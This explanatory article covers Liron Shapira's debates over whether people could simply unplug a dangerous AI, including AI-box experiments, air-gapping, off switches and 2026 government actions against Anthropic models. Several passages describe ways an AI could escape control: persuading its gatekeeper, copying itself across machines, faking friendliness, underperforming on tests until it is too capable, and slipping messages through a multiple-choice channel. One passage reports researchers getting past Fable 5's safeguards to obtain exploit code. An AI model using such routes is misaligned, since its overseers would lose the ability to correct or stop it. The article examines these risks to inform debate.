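# Liron Shapira's replies to the "just unplug it" objection to AI risk

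## Who Liron Shapira is and what the "just unplug it" objection says

Liron Shapira is a software entrepreneur who hosts *Doom Debates*, a YouTube show and podcast about whether artificial intelligence will end humanity's future. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that it will, because he expects companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. One of the most common objections he hears is that people would just unplug a dangerous AI. According to this objection, computers need electricity and humans control the supply, so someone could quickly shut the AI off.

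Shapira (2025), in *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, describes himself as a Berkeley computer science graduate, a software engineer and a founder who went through Y Combinator, a programme for startups. In 2007, aged 20, he came across the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning since the start of that decade that humanity would not survive superintelligent AI. Shapira says he agrees with 95% of what Yudkowsky writes. For years he assumed the danger was decades off, until ChatGPT alarmed him. He started his show, Doom Debates, in mid-2024, after arguing on Twitter and leading chants at protests for PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful systems. In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, Shapira (2026) recalls that he was finally prompted to start it by "hate-listening" to podcasts whose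 hosts went along with guests who dismissed the risk.

His 50% is a P(Doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI permanently ends humanity's future. The figure is loose, and in February 2026 he said one could use the entire range from 10% to 90%. The date attached to it has also moved, from 2040 in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a July 2025 conversation, to 2050 in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* about a year later. By doom he means the permanent loss of more than 99% of the value the future could have held, which covers extinction and probably also a future in which people live on as what he has called "powerless zoo animals". He uses the number mainly to show whom he disagrees with. He has no real disagreement with a guest who says 12%, but he calls 0.01% indefensible. Anyone who is sure that the plug will always work should have a P(Doom) near 0.01%, so the objection matters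 a good deal to him.

### The Doom Train

Shapira organizes objections to AI risk along what he calls the Doom Train. The track is the chain of claims a person must accept to reach a high P(Doom), and each objection is a stop where a passenger may get off. The economist Robin Hanson, who can picture a century without superintelligence, gets off at the first stop. By Shapira's account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun stays on almost to the end, then gets off because he expects engineers to work out how to control AI, as they usually do. Shapira admits that the claims form a "lattice work of arguments" rather than a single line. He lets newcomers raise their objections in any order.

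He showed all 83 stops on the track in an episode of 7 June 2025. Two days later he released a live version from Manifest 2025, a forecasting conference, where he tried a shorter list of eleven on the audience. Metacast's *Doom Debates*, a podcast listing, gives the main headings. The track opens with "AGI isn't coming soon" (AGI is AI that can do the full range of things people can do), followed by the claim that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence, and then "AI won't be a physical threat".

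The unplugging objection fits naturally under that third heading. The reasoning is that an AI is only code, the code runs on machines in a building, and people control the building. Shapira spends only about a minute on this heading in a 28-minute episode, and roughly 80 seconds of the 44 minutes at Manifest.

But people who talk about unplugging often rely on a claim from a later stop. Some trust the laboratories to catch a dangerous system before it escapes, which is the stop "We have a safe AI development process". Others assume there will be plenty of time to react, which is the stop "AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace". Someone can accept that unplugging wouldn't work and still hold either belief.

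A passenger needs only one good objection to get off the train, while Shapira has to answer all of them. If unplugging worked against an AI of any ability, that objection would be enough by itself. A person could accept that superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody knows how to give it decent goals, and that it would aim to take over the planet, and still not be worried. But refuting the objection proves very little, because the passenger may well get off at the next stop.

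### "Can it" and "will it"

Because 83 stops are too many for everyday use, Shapira also sorts them into two groups. He explained the division in spring 2026, in his second debate with Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist and social media personality who is optimistic about AI. Shapira told him that every stop answers one of two questions, whether AI can kill everybody or whether it will. About half of the stops amount to "it can't", and the rest to "it won't", even if it could. Shapira has used the same division in conversation with the journalist Robert Wright.

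The "just unplug it" objection is about whether an AI could kill everyone. Someone making it may grant that the AI is brilliant and wants everyone dead, but claims that people would switch it off first. Israetel's own favourite argument is about what the AI would want. He thinks a superintelligence would keep people alive because it would learn more from a flourishing civilisation than from a ruined one, and that argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could switch the AI off.

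Israetel did bring up the plug, though, while the two men were discussing "can it". He said that if you asked ChatGPT how it would fight a war against humanity, it would reply that it is stuck in a data centre: "One person pulls the plug, and I'm dead." He meant this as a description of the present. He put the chance that AI could kill everyone at pretty much zero for now and basically 100% eventually, and he later told Shapira that if a superintelligence really wanted to kill us, "we're not gonna stop it". He guessed that AI would need another five to fifteen years to become independent of human miners and factory workers, and that by the early or mid-2030s it might be able to kill nearly everyone, for instance with an engineered virus.

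Shapira's dates are somewhat earlier, and he doesn't think AI has to wait for robots. He said it already has a million bodies, namely the people it can pay online. In the scenario he considers most likely, an AI first gains control of a great many devices, either by taking them over or because people hand them to it. It obeys some humans for a while, then stops, and nobody can restore control. In that scenario, it gets harder every year to say who could pull the plug, well before anything looks like a war.

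The "can it" and "will it" questions overlap somewhat here, because an AI that people can unplug has a reason to behave. Israetel relies heavily on this point. He argues that attacking humans would be suicide for an AI until AI runs the whole industrial chain that keeps it alive, and that anything deserving the name of superintelligence would see that. This is a reasonable argument about the near future, but it is less comforting given another of his remarks, that a strategic AI with bad motives would "fake it like it loves all of us until the very end". If he is right about both, nobody will see a reason to pull the plug during the years when doing so would still work.

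### Switching off, boxing and stopping development

"Just unplug it" can refer to three quite different plans, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The most literal version of the objection is that people can switch off an AI that is already running, as they would unplug a smoking toaster. Somebody would have to notice the problem, know which machines the system is running on, and act before the damage is done. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes AI firms building emergency brakes, and adds that no actual red button exists. A firm can turn off individual servers, but a really strong system runs across many computers, and researchers don't yet know whether humans could stop one that was designed to evade them. This doesn't show that a shutdown is impossible, since a company that owns all of those servers can in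 principle turn them off, but it does show that stopping an AI can be harder than unplugging a toaster.

Boxing means isolating the AI from the beginning, before anything has gone wrong, so that it can affect the world only through a narrow, watched channel. For example, the AI might run on a computer with an air gap, meaning no physical connection to the internet or any other network, and with one screen that one person reads. The weak point is that person. People would build such a machine for its answers, so someone has to read them and eventually act on them.

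Another option is to stop development, meaning that companies or governments decide not to train or release a more capable AI, as a carmaker might scrap a model after a bad crash test. This requires a test result alarming enough to act on and people willing to give up what the product would have earned, but nobody has to fight a dangerous machine.

A reply that defeats one of these plans may not defeat the others. If an AI has copied itself to thousands of computers, pulling one plug is useless, but that doesn't count against a box that would have kept it on a single machine. An AI might persuade the guard at its box to let it out, but a system that nobody has trained can't persuade anyone. Commercial pressure explains why a firm might refuse to halt its research or to confine its best product to a room with one screen. It's a much weaker explanation of why the firm would leave the power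 on once the product was visibly trying to kill its customers. When Shapira answers the objection, it helps to check which plan the objector had in mind and which one the answer addresses.

Shapira supports stopping AI development, and has chanted for a pause through a megaphone. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* he defends Yudkowsky's proposal for an international treaty against building superintelligence. Under the treaty, a force could enter a rogue data centre and shut it down, peacefully if the operators cooperate and by airstrike if they refuse every other demand. This would amount to governments unplugging AI in advance, whereas Shapira disputes the assumption that the stop will happen by itself when people need it. Matheus, a video maker at the February 2026 talk, put his P(Doom) at around 80% if humanity ends up building superintelligence, "but probably lower considering that we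 could stop it".

Shapira explains why he doubts people would stop AI in time as part of his five-point case in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*. Engineers normally make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. He argues that this process breaks down with superintelligence, because in the first serious failure people also lose the ability to make fixes. If so, they have to decide to stop before the event that would have convinced everyone it was necessary. The argument depends on there being no useful failures earlier on. Warning shots, meaning harmful incidents short of catastrophe, might frighten people into acting while they can still make fixes, but whether they would act depends on politics as much as on the technology.

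### The AI-box experiments

Boxing has the longest history of the three plans, and Yudkowsky ran its best-known test. In 2002, when others on a mailing list said they would keep a superintelligence in a box and refuse to let it out, he offered to play the AI while a volunteer played the gatekeeper. The two typed messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep paying attention but could win just by refusing to let the AI out. The rules barred Yudkowsky from offering real money or favours. By his account, the first two gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two.

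These games changed how people in Yudkowsky's circle talked about isolation, and Shapira and the streamer Destiny were still discussing the problem when they debated in 2026. The reasoning is that if a human with a keyboard can talk his way out of the box, something far better at persuasion should find it easier.

The games are weak evidence. Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so outsiders know who won but not how. The winning argument might persuade a trained guard with the world at stake, or it might work only in a game, where a gatekeeper who opens the box loses a little money and nobody dies. The players were volunteers from a small group already interested in the subject, and five games are too few to estimate a success rate. Two of the five gatekeepers kept the box shut by continuing to say no, which is all the people on the mailing list had claimed they would do.

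## The debate with Destiny: isolation, persuasion and warning shots

In 2017 the streamer Destiny (Steven Bonnell) spent part of a broadcast arguing with fans who thought AI might wipe out humanity. Nine years later he came on Doom Debates, where Shapira played him a clip of it in *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*. In the clip, Destiny says that by the time people can build a self-improving AI, they'll have worked so hard on it that they'll know exactly what they're making. He adds that experts put such an AI thirty to fifty years away. Shapira reminded him that he had also proposed an air gap. Destiny was mostly amazed that the clip was so old.

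Apple Podcasts dates the episode to 17 February 2026. The two men recorded it by early February, because Shapira says an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, came out the day before, and he released an episode about that essay on 4 February.

By then Destiny had stopped relying on the air gap. He argues about politics for a living and said he hadn't read deeply about AI risk, but he agreed almost at once that a very capable AI could get past human defences. Shapira asked him to imagine computers a million times as good at hacking as Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Destiny replied that with so many digital minds working on the problem, it seemed inevitable that they'd figure it out. He made fun of his old proposal, saying you might have a perfectly isolated machine and then a man walks in with a pacemaker that happens to have a wireless connection.

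Careful builders could deal with the pacemaker by searching visitors. Shapira's own case against isolation is mostly about what people would do. He argues that AI will be very good at persuading them and that companies don't want to isolate it anyway.

### The master persuader

Shapira thinks the easiest way for an AI to overpower humanity is to "mess with people's psychology". He takes the phrase "master persuader" from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. His example is a combination of Steve Jobs and Hitler who can message each person privately. To show that this has already begun, he pointed to an AI that won at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. By his account, it worked on each player separately and was so friendly that everybody liked it.

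Later in the conversation he described how an AI might use this skill. In his example, a company sells businesses a slightly shady AI whose job is to make them money. The AI works out that messaging people is legal, and that plenty of ordinary people already join multi-level marketing schemes such as Herbalife because a Facebook friend asked them to. So it recruits sellers, who recruit more sellers, as in a pyramid scheme. Shapira expects it would make many millions of dollars. He said he was confident that "today's AIs will talk their way into a lot of power".

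He also thinks people's fondness for AI will protect it. He mentioned high-school students who say they do whatever Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, tells them. He admitted that he can't help feeling warmly towards his own AIs, though he knows he should be suspicious. For this reason he doubts anyone would manage to shut down the data centres, even if they contained all the dangerous AIs.

Persuading a guard is very different from recruiting a sales force, though. To get out of a box, an AI has to win over one particular person, who may have orders to refuse, as the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's games did. A pyramid scheme can work even if nearly everyone refuses. If one person in a thousand said yes, ten million messages would bring in ten thousand recruits, so the AI wouldn't need to be very persuasive. But an AI behind an air gap can't send any messages. The pyramid scheme is a reason to worry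 about an AI that is already online, but it doesn't count against the air gap that Destiny proposed in 2017.

It's also unclear how much the recruits would help once somebody decided to cut the power. People who joined to sell a product have no obvious reason to defend a data centre. The money might help the AI more than the recruits would, since it could pay for computers somewhere else.

### How Cicero won at Diplomacy

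The Diplomacy-playing AI is real, but it doesn't seem to have won by charm. A team at Meta built it and named it Cicero. In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private, then all move at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022. Over 40 games, it sent 5,277 messages and scored more than double the human average. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

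Cicero's planning engine predicted what the other players would do and chose a move. A language model trained on nearly 13 million messages from human games then wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or strategically poor. Bakhtin and colleagues designed Cicero so that any message about its own move that turn matched its plan at the time, partly for the sake of honesty. Its actual move could still differ from what it had said, because it recalculated the plan whenever it sent or received a message.

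A high score could come from either the talking or the planning. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played one another, with three copies able to send messages and four silent. The three talkers used ordinary English in a third of the games, sent only messages about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. The most useful kind of talk gained a player about 0.2 of a supply center (the territories that count as points) compared with random messages, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing as France rather than Russia gained a player 2.8.

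Copies of the same program may have little to gain from persuading one another, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran two dozen games that included humans. They asked the human players to enter their intended moves before negotiating, which let them see when a player switched to a move that another player had suggested. Cicero won nearly every game, even against top players. But the humans could reliably tell which player was the AI, and the researchers found Cicero less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players.

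Super-persuasion means talking people into things that no human could talk them into, and Cicero was less persuasive than an ordinary human. This is only weak evidence about AI in 2026, because Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which is tiny by current standards. Newer models may be far more persuasive, but Shapira can't use Cicero to prove it. The games are better evidence for a different worry, that an AI can use good planning to beat people at a game about persuasion even when it is worse at persuading than they are.

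### Why companies don't use the box

When Destiny brought up Yudkowsky's AI-box games, Shapira said they no longer mattered, "because nobody's even trying to box the AI". An AI doesn't need to persuade a guard to let it out if companies already sell access to it and compete, for profit, to get it as far out of the box as possible.

Shapira made the same point more vividly in a livestream on 29 May 2026, *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The "Off Switch" Debate*. He imagined a researcher who announces that a new model will only be allowed to answer multiple-choice questions. The researcher's boss replies that a coworker is training a model in two days, and asks who should get the bonus. Meanwhile, in the same scenario, Elon Musk says he'll train his in five hours. Shapira exaggerated the training times as a joke, but the competitive pressure is real. A researcher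 who slows down bears the full burden of being careful, and everyone is still exposed to whatever the rivals build.

This convincingly explains why companies might not box their AI voluntarily, but not whether a box would work. Shapira conceded on the same livestream that if all the AI companies agreed to such a restriction, "I think that would buy time." So his objection is largely political. If isolation does buy time, a government could require it of every company at once, and the careful researcher would no longer lose out to a coworker.

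Shapira could reply that the companies would fight such a law, and they probably would. But he campaigns for a pause in AI development, which would cost them much more than isolating their most dangerous models. If he thinks commercial pressure would prevent boxing, he should expect it to prevent a pause too. And if public alarm could overcome that pressure in one case, it might in the other.

### Waiting for a Hiroshima

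Destiny's main disagreement was about public alarm. He thought AI would probably be easy to control once people recognized the danger, and he called this a "human seriousness problem" more than a technical one. Big data centres are hard to hide because they need power lines and give off heat. He compared them to the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. He suggested that if an AI did something terrible, governments might use thermal imaging to find server farms and bomb them.

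Shapira agreed with much of this. He wants remote shutoffs in AI chips, a requirement that chips report how people are using them, and international treaties. He told Destiny that he is a libertarian and a capitalist, and that he finds such central control really annoying. But he wants governments to have the shutoff button ready before anything terrible happens, while Destiny hoped that a terrible event would prompt them to act.

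Destiny argued it was good that the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because the whole world saw what nuclear weapons could do while the damage was still small in scale. Otherwise, he said, countries might have built up enormous stockpiles before the first nuclear exchange. He similarly hoped for an AI disaster that does significant damage without destroying a country, after which everyone agrees to "get a handle on this".

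Shapira heard a similar view from Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. Smith thinks people don't really understand a big danger until a small version of it happens. His example is fertilizer, which anyone could buy in bulk without attracting attention until Timothy McVeigh used it in a bomb that killed a couple of hundred people. When Smith reads about AI agents going off track, his P(Doom) goes down, because each incident is a warning to society.

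But Smith also made a point that complicates the Hiroshima comparison: after the first nuclear weapons killed people, countries built about 70,000 more. He thinks that by around 1982 there may have been enough to bring down civilisation, and governments made deep cuts only later. The warning may have helped to stop governments from using the bomb again, but they kept building more. That sort of restraint wouldn't help much with superintelligence. A warhead can sit in a silo for forty years without hurting anyone, but Shapira fears that a superintelligence would act on its own once somebody had built it.

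Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, has put a number on the hope for a warning shot. According to the Apple Podcasts page, he and Shapira debated his estimate, a P(Doom) of 2.6%, in an episode released a week before Destiny's. Adelstein gets there by multiplying five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have already gone wrong:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
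| Companies build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training leaves them with catastrophically bad aims | 30% |
| Better methods fail to fix this | 30% |
| People don't shut the AI down after a near miss | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

Without the near-miss step, the answer would be about 6.5%. Adelstein reasons that before an AI could take over the world, it would go through a stage when it had similar aims but couldn't yet achieve them. It might then try and fail, or researchers might catch it plotting in a test. He expects a dramatic enough incident to lead to a shutdown, much as the Chernobyl disaster turned countries against nuclear power. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are less hopeful. They think a clumsy disaster would come from a much weaker AI, and that the laboratories could use it as a reason to restrict everyone else while they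 raced ahead.

Shapira objects that the 2.6% estimate may rest on the "multiple stage fallacy". Almost any outcome will look unlikely if you split it into enough steps and give each one moderate odds. This seems a fair worry about the near-miss step. Adelstein needs a 60% chance of a shutdown in a world where companies have gone ahead and built superintelligent agents, and where two rounds of attempts to give them decent aims have failed. The people in that world may not be inclined to stop promptly.

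Destiny was much less sure that a warning would come at all. When Shapira asked for the chance of one in the next ten years, Destiny first wanted to say under 5%, then settled on 15% to 25% over five to ten years. If one did come, he was 90% optimistic that humanity would get AI under control, though he added that he had to be optimistic because he was human. Even his highest figure leaves a 75% chance of no warning shot in that period. That could be because AI had stayed fairly harmless or, worse, because the first serious incident was one humanity could not recover from. Destiny himself also suggested that people might by then rely on AI too heavily to give it up.

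Shapira called the hope reasonable but said the timing would have to be lucky, since the warning must arrive before an ordinary laptop can run a superintelligence. If everything happened in the right order, he said, "we might squeeze through". He added that his own P(Doom) is only 50%, and that when people ask how humanity survives in the other half, he typically answers that "we're smart enough to hit the off button".

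That is a large concession to the people who say "just unplug it". Shapira evidently thinks they could turn out to be right, but it bothers him that they're counting on it without getting the button ready. That preparation looks unlikely if Smith is right about politics. He told Shapira that policymakers never take drastic action against something that has never happened. Governments would then start work on the off button only after the warning shot, and Shapira's lucky timing would have to leave them long enough to finish it.

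### Destiny's change of mind

At the beginning of the episode, Destiny put the chance of human extinction, from AI or any other cause, at under 1% over the next hundred years. He gave under 5% for a catastrophe that left less than a tenth of humanity alive. At the end, Shapira asked for his probability of AI doom in the next twenty years, and Destiny said, "I'll up it to five percent". Shapira was delighted and told him that this was the lower edge of the "sane zone", which runs from 5% to 95%.

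The increase is larger than it sounds because the two figures cover different periods, and a 5% risk over twenty years means at least a 5% risk over a hundred. But Destiny may have had different events in mind, since his first figure was for human extinction, while doom in Shapira's sense could leave some people alive.

Destiny had said throughout that he was "vibing" his estimates, and in his closing remarks he said that conceptually he was still pretty much where he had started, so the new number is weak evidence that Shapira's arguments changed his mind. But he said that if he saw an AI carry out a serious hack or cause physical destruction, his P(Doom) would probably rise by twenty or thirty points almost instantly.

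## The caller Alverin: an AI in a bunker, and stopping in time

Three months after the Destiny episode, a viewer named Alverin joined the livestream of 29 May 2026 to argue that people could wait until AI became dangerous and then stop it. He does customer service in the healthcare industry, mostly helping people log into their accounts. He had once talked about AI doom on Destiny's stream, and joked that Shapira might credit him with giving Destiny the idea. Although he argued for waiting, Alverin put his P(Doom) at 49%, with 2% for a utopia and the other 49% for a future in which researchers never get AI to improve itself.

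### The bunker

Alverin measures AI on a scale he calls ASIQ, where 100 means a model is as intelligent as all of society working on a problem together. He thinks companies are aiming for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. Under his plan, they would halt that process at 100 and keep the model on an air-gapped computer in a bunker beneath the United States. People could ask it questions, but it could answer only by picking from options they had written.

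Alverin assumes that every model is adversarial underneath and seems helpful only because companies trained it to be. But an AI that can only tick boxes would have to persuade someone to free it, and he thinks that would be extraordinarily hard. He said that all of society together couldn't write a document that would make him do something he knew was harmful to himself. He guessed that super-persuasion might take an ASIQ of 1,000, or even 10,000, whereas a model at 100 could probably solve many forms of cancer. If so, an AI could be enormously useful across a wide range of ASIQs and still be unable to talk its way out.

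Alverin also answered Shapira's point that companies rush their models onto the market. He said they do that because chatbots are all they have. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought his company had achieved recursive self-improvement, Alverin said, he would phone the president before trying to automate call centres. Near the end of the call, Alverin added that no company would waste computing power on replacing McDonald's workers when it could use it to build a better model. That's a plausible reason to keep the AI off the market, but it's awkward for his plan, because the company would be keeping the AI in the bunker so that it could go on improving itself, which Alverin wants to forbid.

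### The Ouija board

Shapira doubted that anyone would settle for an AI that only ticks a few boxes, because people want elaborate answers. He said that asking enough multiple-choice questions "adds up to anything", since you can keep asking the AI which letter comes next, as with a Ouija board. The more useful the answers you want, the more output you have to let through, and the more chances the AI has to manipulate you. Alverin granted that an AI might persuade people this way over decades. Shapira replied that it wouldn't take decades, because by the time the answers were interesting, the AI would already have said a lot.

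Suppose every question has four options. Each answer then carries at most 2 bits, the information in two evenly balanced yes-or-no answers, and ten answers can pick out one possibility from 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. To spell something, the AI needs three questions per letter, because two can distinguish only 16 of the 26 letters, while three can distinguish 64 characters, which leaves room for spaces and punctuation. Ten questions therefore give it three letters, with one question to spare. A persuasive message of 300 words runs to about 1,800 characters, or 5,400 questions. At one question a minute, eight hours a day, the AI would finish it in a little over eleven working days.

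Shapira is therefore right that it needn't take decades, but people would have to invite the AI to spell out words. If they only ever ask it to choose among four drugs, it can't send them a sentence, however many times they ask, unless somebody decodes its choices as letters.

A few bits can also be very valuable. If chemists have a list of 1,048,576 compounds and want the one most likely to cure a certain cancer, they can divide the list into quarters, ask the AI which quarter it's in, and repeat the process with that quarter. After ten questions they have a single compound. That answer could save millions of lives, and it contains no argument. So an AI can be useful through a channel far too narrow for persuasion, at least when people can list the possibilities beforehand.

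Shapira's broader claim, that an AI's power to help you is closely tied to its power to hurt you, holds up better. An adversarial AI could choose a compound that cures the cancer, passes every trial and causes something worse twenty years later. It wouldn't have to persuade anyone, because the chemists had already decided to act on its answer. They could ask only questions whose answers they can check, but that would rule out some of the questions they most want to ask. It's hard to write four options for "how do we build a safe superintelligence?" without already knowing most of the answer. After a few successful drugs, somebody would want to know why they work and would suggest letting the AI explain.

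### How smart an AI has to be to persuade

Alverin made the AI's task harder by imagining that it had to persuade people with just one document. People join cults and send their savings to swindlers, but usually after weeks of persuasion, and an AI advising a president would have that much time. Yudkowsky, one human far below 100 on Alverin's scale, won most of his AI-box games. Such games may not be strong evidence, but they hardly suggest that an AI would need the intelligence of ten civilisations to persuade someone to let it out.

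Shapira's best guess was that persuasion and autonomy would arrive at about the same time. Today's AIs still need his advice on large programming projects. He thinks this is because they can't yet pursue a goal effectively over a long period, and that they fall short as persuaders for much the same reason. He expects that once an AI can build, maintain and make money from an online service, it will also be able to run its own influence campaigns. He allowed that progress might be "lumpy", and Cicero, which planned better than it persuaded, is an example.

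Alverin replied that his AI would have no internet connection, so instead of campaigning online it would have to directly influence the president, Hassabis or OpenAI head Sam Altman. Shapira conceded that he could picture a model that only the president consults, that mostly answers questions authentically, as GPT seems to today, and that can't yet kill everyone in an hour. "I can imagine that we buy ourselves time," he said, though he thinks people can gain less time as AI becomes more intelligent and widespread. This goes further than his concession about multiple-choice answers, because he seems to have been picturing an adviser that could talk freely.

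The bunker would also have to keep thieves out, because a thief could remove the AI without the AI having to persuade anybody. Shapira mentioned a claim that hackers had accessed the weights of Mythos, a powerful model made by Anthropic, but he didn't know whether it was true. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.) Earlier on the livestream he had read out a post by Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. Barnes wrote that security at the laboratories probably isn't good enough to stop adversaries from stealing dangerous models.

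### Waiting until it looks dangerous

Someone also has to notice when the model reaches 100. Alverin asked whether researchers would recognise an ASIQ of 70 and decide to pause there. Shapira's producer, Ori, took the question because a power cut had disconnected Shapira from the show. Ori said that even Yudkowsky hasn't specified where the line is. He also described a public letter in which Nobel laureates and others call for international "red lines" on AI without saying what they should be.

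Barnes' post is also discouraging on this point, since she wrote that METR is struggling to build tests fast enough to keep up with new models. Testing is even harder if the model is adversarial, as Alverin assumes, because it then has a reason to do badly on the tests until it is well past 100.

Alverin thought that the people building AI would want to slow down more as they got closer. He suggested that they neglect safety now because no model has yet caused a mass catastrophe. Shapira agreed that it would be "very convenient" if the moment when AI looks frightening were also the right moment to stop, but he doesn't expect a stop button to be available by then.

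Shapira gave a further reason less than three weeks later, on 16 June, when he talked to the podcaster Nathan Labenz and his co-host Prakash Narayanan. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, he says progress follows an "Icarus graph", in which life keeps getting better as humanity flies closer to the sun, and then it plummets. Every new model makes his code faster and helps his business run better, so he sees no natural point at which stopping would feel right. If he's right, Alverin's researchers could get very close to the danger while feeling better about AI than ever, and only a warning shot might still change their minds.

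### Two off buttons

Shapira then supposed, for the sake of argument, that people would get lucky and AI would look frightening while there was still time to stop. In that case, he said, people should be preparing now. He thinks the AI companies clearly aren't, and that this "exposes the lie" in the idea that they'll stop later. Alverin couldn't see what there was to prepare, reasoning that if Hassabis tells his staff not to develop the next model, they won't.

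Shapira answered that preparing to stop means at least two things. One is an internal off button that lets a company shut down its own data centres quickly. He suspected that security teams at a large fraction of AI companies were already working on this, though probably not at Elon Musk's. He didn't know whether they had a plan for an AI that had already spread to other people's machines.

The other is an agreement to stop, which he called "social technology". A chief executive who orders a halt needs the board's support, and the board will worry about rivals who haven't halted. Unless the companies have coordinated beforehand, he said, the board will fire the chief executive and appoint one who doesn't think it's time to stop yet. Alverin thought this coordination would come from government.

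This explains how Shapira can be so sceptical about unplugging AI and still put his hopes in an off button. People who say "just unplug it" assume that a switch exists and that somebody will use it. Shapira grants that the data centre probably does have a switch, at least for now. He doubts that anyone will be in a position to use it, because nobody has made the agreement that would let a company shut down its best model without losing to a competitor. In his conversation with the journalist Claire Berlinski, Shapira called having a pause button ready to go the "least insane policy solution" he had seen, and he would press it today. He thinks it could work while AI still depends on big data centres, but he expects that to last only a few more years, and he doesn't expect even a good pause button to gain much time.

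But his accusation of dishonesty seems too quick. A company that prepared by itself would achieve little, for the same reason that a chief executive who stopped alone would lose their job. In the June conversation, Labenz reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they were at least open to a coordinated slowdown. Shapira was pleased and wanted many more people to say so.

### Mythos and the order that Trump postponed

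Alverin imagined the CIA discovering that Google DeepMind had a self-improving model. Officials would tell the company that they knew where all its data centres were and that it had to stop. Ori interrupted to say that this had "literally just happened with Mythos", apart from the self-improvement, and that it hadn't ended in responsible oversight. He said the government began to pay attention when it saw how many unknown software flaws the model could find, but then the profit motive got in the way.

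The news reports from that month mostly support his account. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because it feared hackers would use the model against critical infrastructure, and the White House was considering an executive order after the model's debut. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before releasing them. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed it after hearing from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

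But Anthropic and OpenAI also want to make money, and both favoured the voluntary vetting, so the profit motive can't be the only explanation. The order was also much weaker than anything Alverin had in mind. Semafor notes that it wouldn't have created a licensing regime, so companies could have declined to take part.

The lobbyists won only a short delay. On 2 June, four days after the call, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. That order is also voluntary, and it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

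### The Fable ban

Ten days later, the government used a different power to take two models off the market, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both have the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control order to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the Commerce Department sent the order. The law firm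 Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing this down, but it tested the claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day, after nineteen days without it.

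Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute argues in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become taking down Anthropic. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That counts slightly against Thierer's theory, though a request is much milder than a ban.

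Alverin can take some encouragement from this. The government made a company withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people on the day it sent the letter, without a treaty or, apparently, much preparation. But officials were worried about what human hackers might do with a model that was already on sale, and they heard about the problem from outside researchers. A model in a bunker would have no customers and perhaps no outside testers, so the government would have to find out about it some other way. The ban also concerned access to two finished models and didn't forbid Anthropic to train another.

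Shapira was delighted anyway. "I'm a simple man. I see AI getting paused," he told Labenz and Narayanan four days into the ban. He called it a "clown show", with bad motives and no real thought for China or a treaty. But he was glad it had greatly widened the Overton window, the range of policies people take seriously, because technology companies could no longer think of themselves as untouchable. He wants almost the reverse of the ban, a pause that would keep Fable and all the other existing models but stop companies from building more capable ones for a while.

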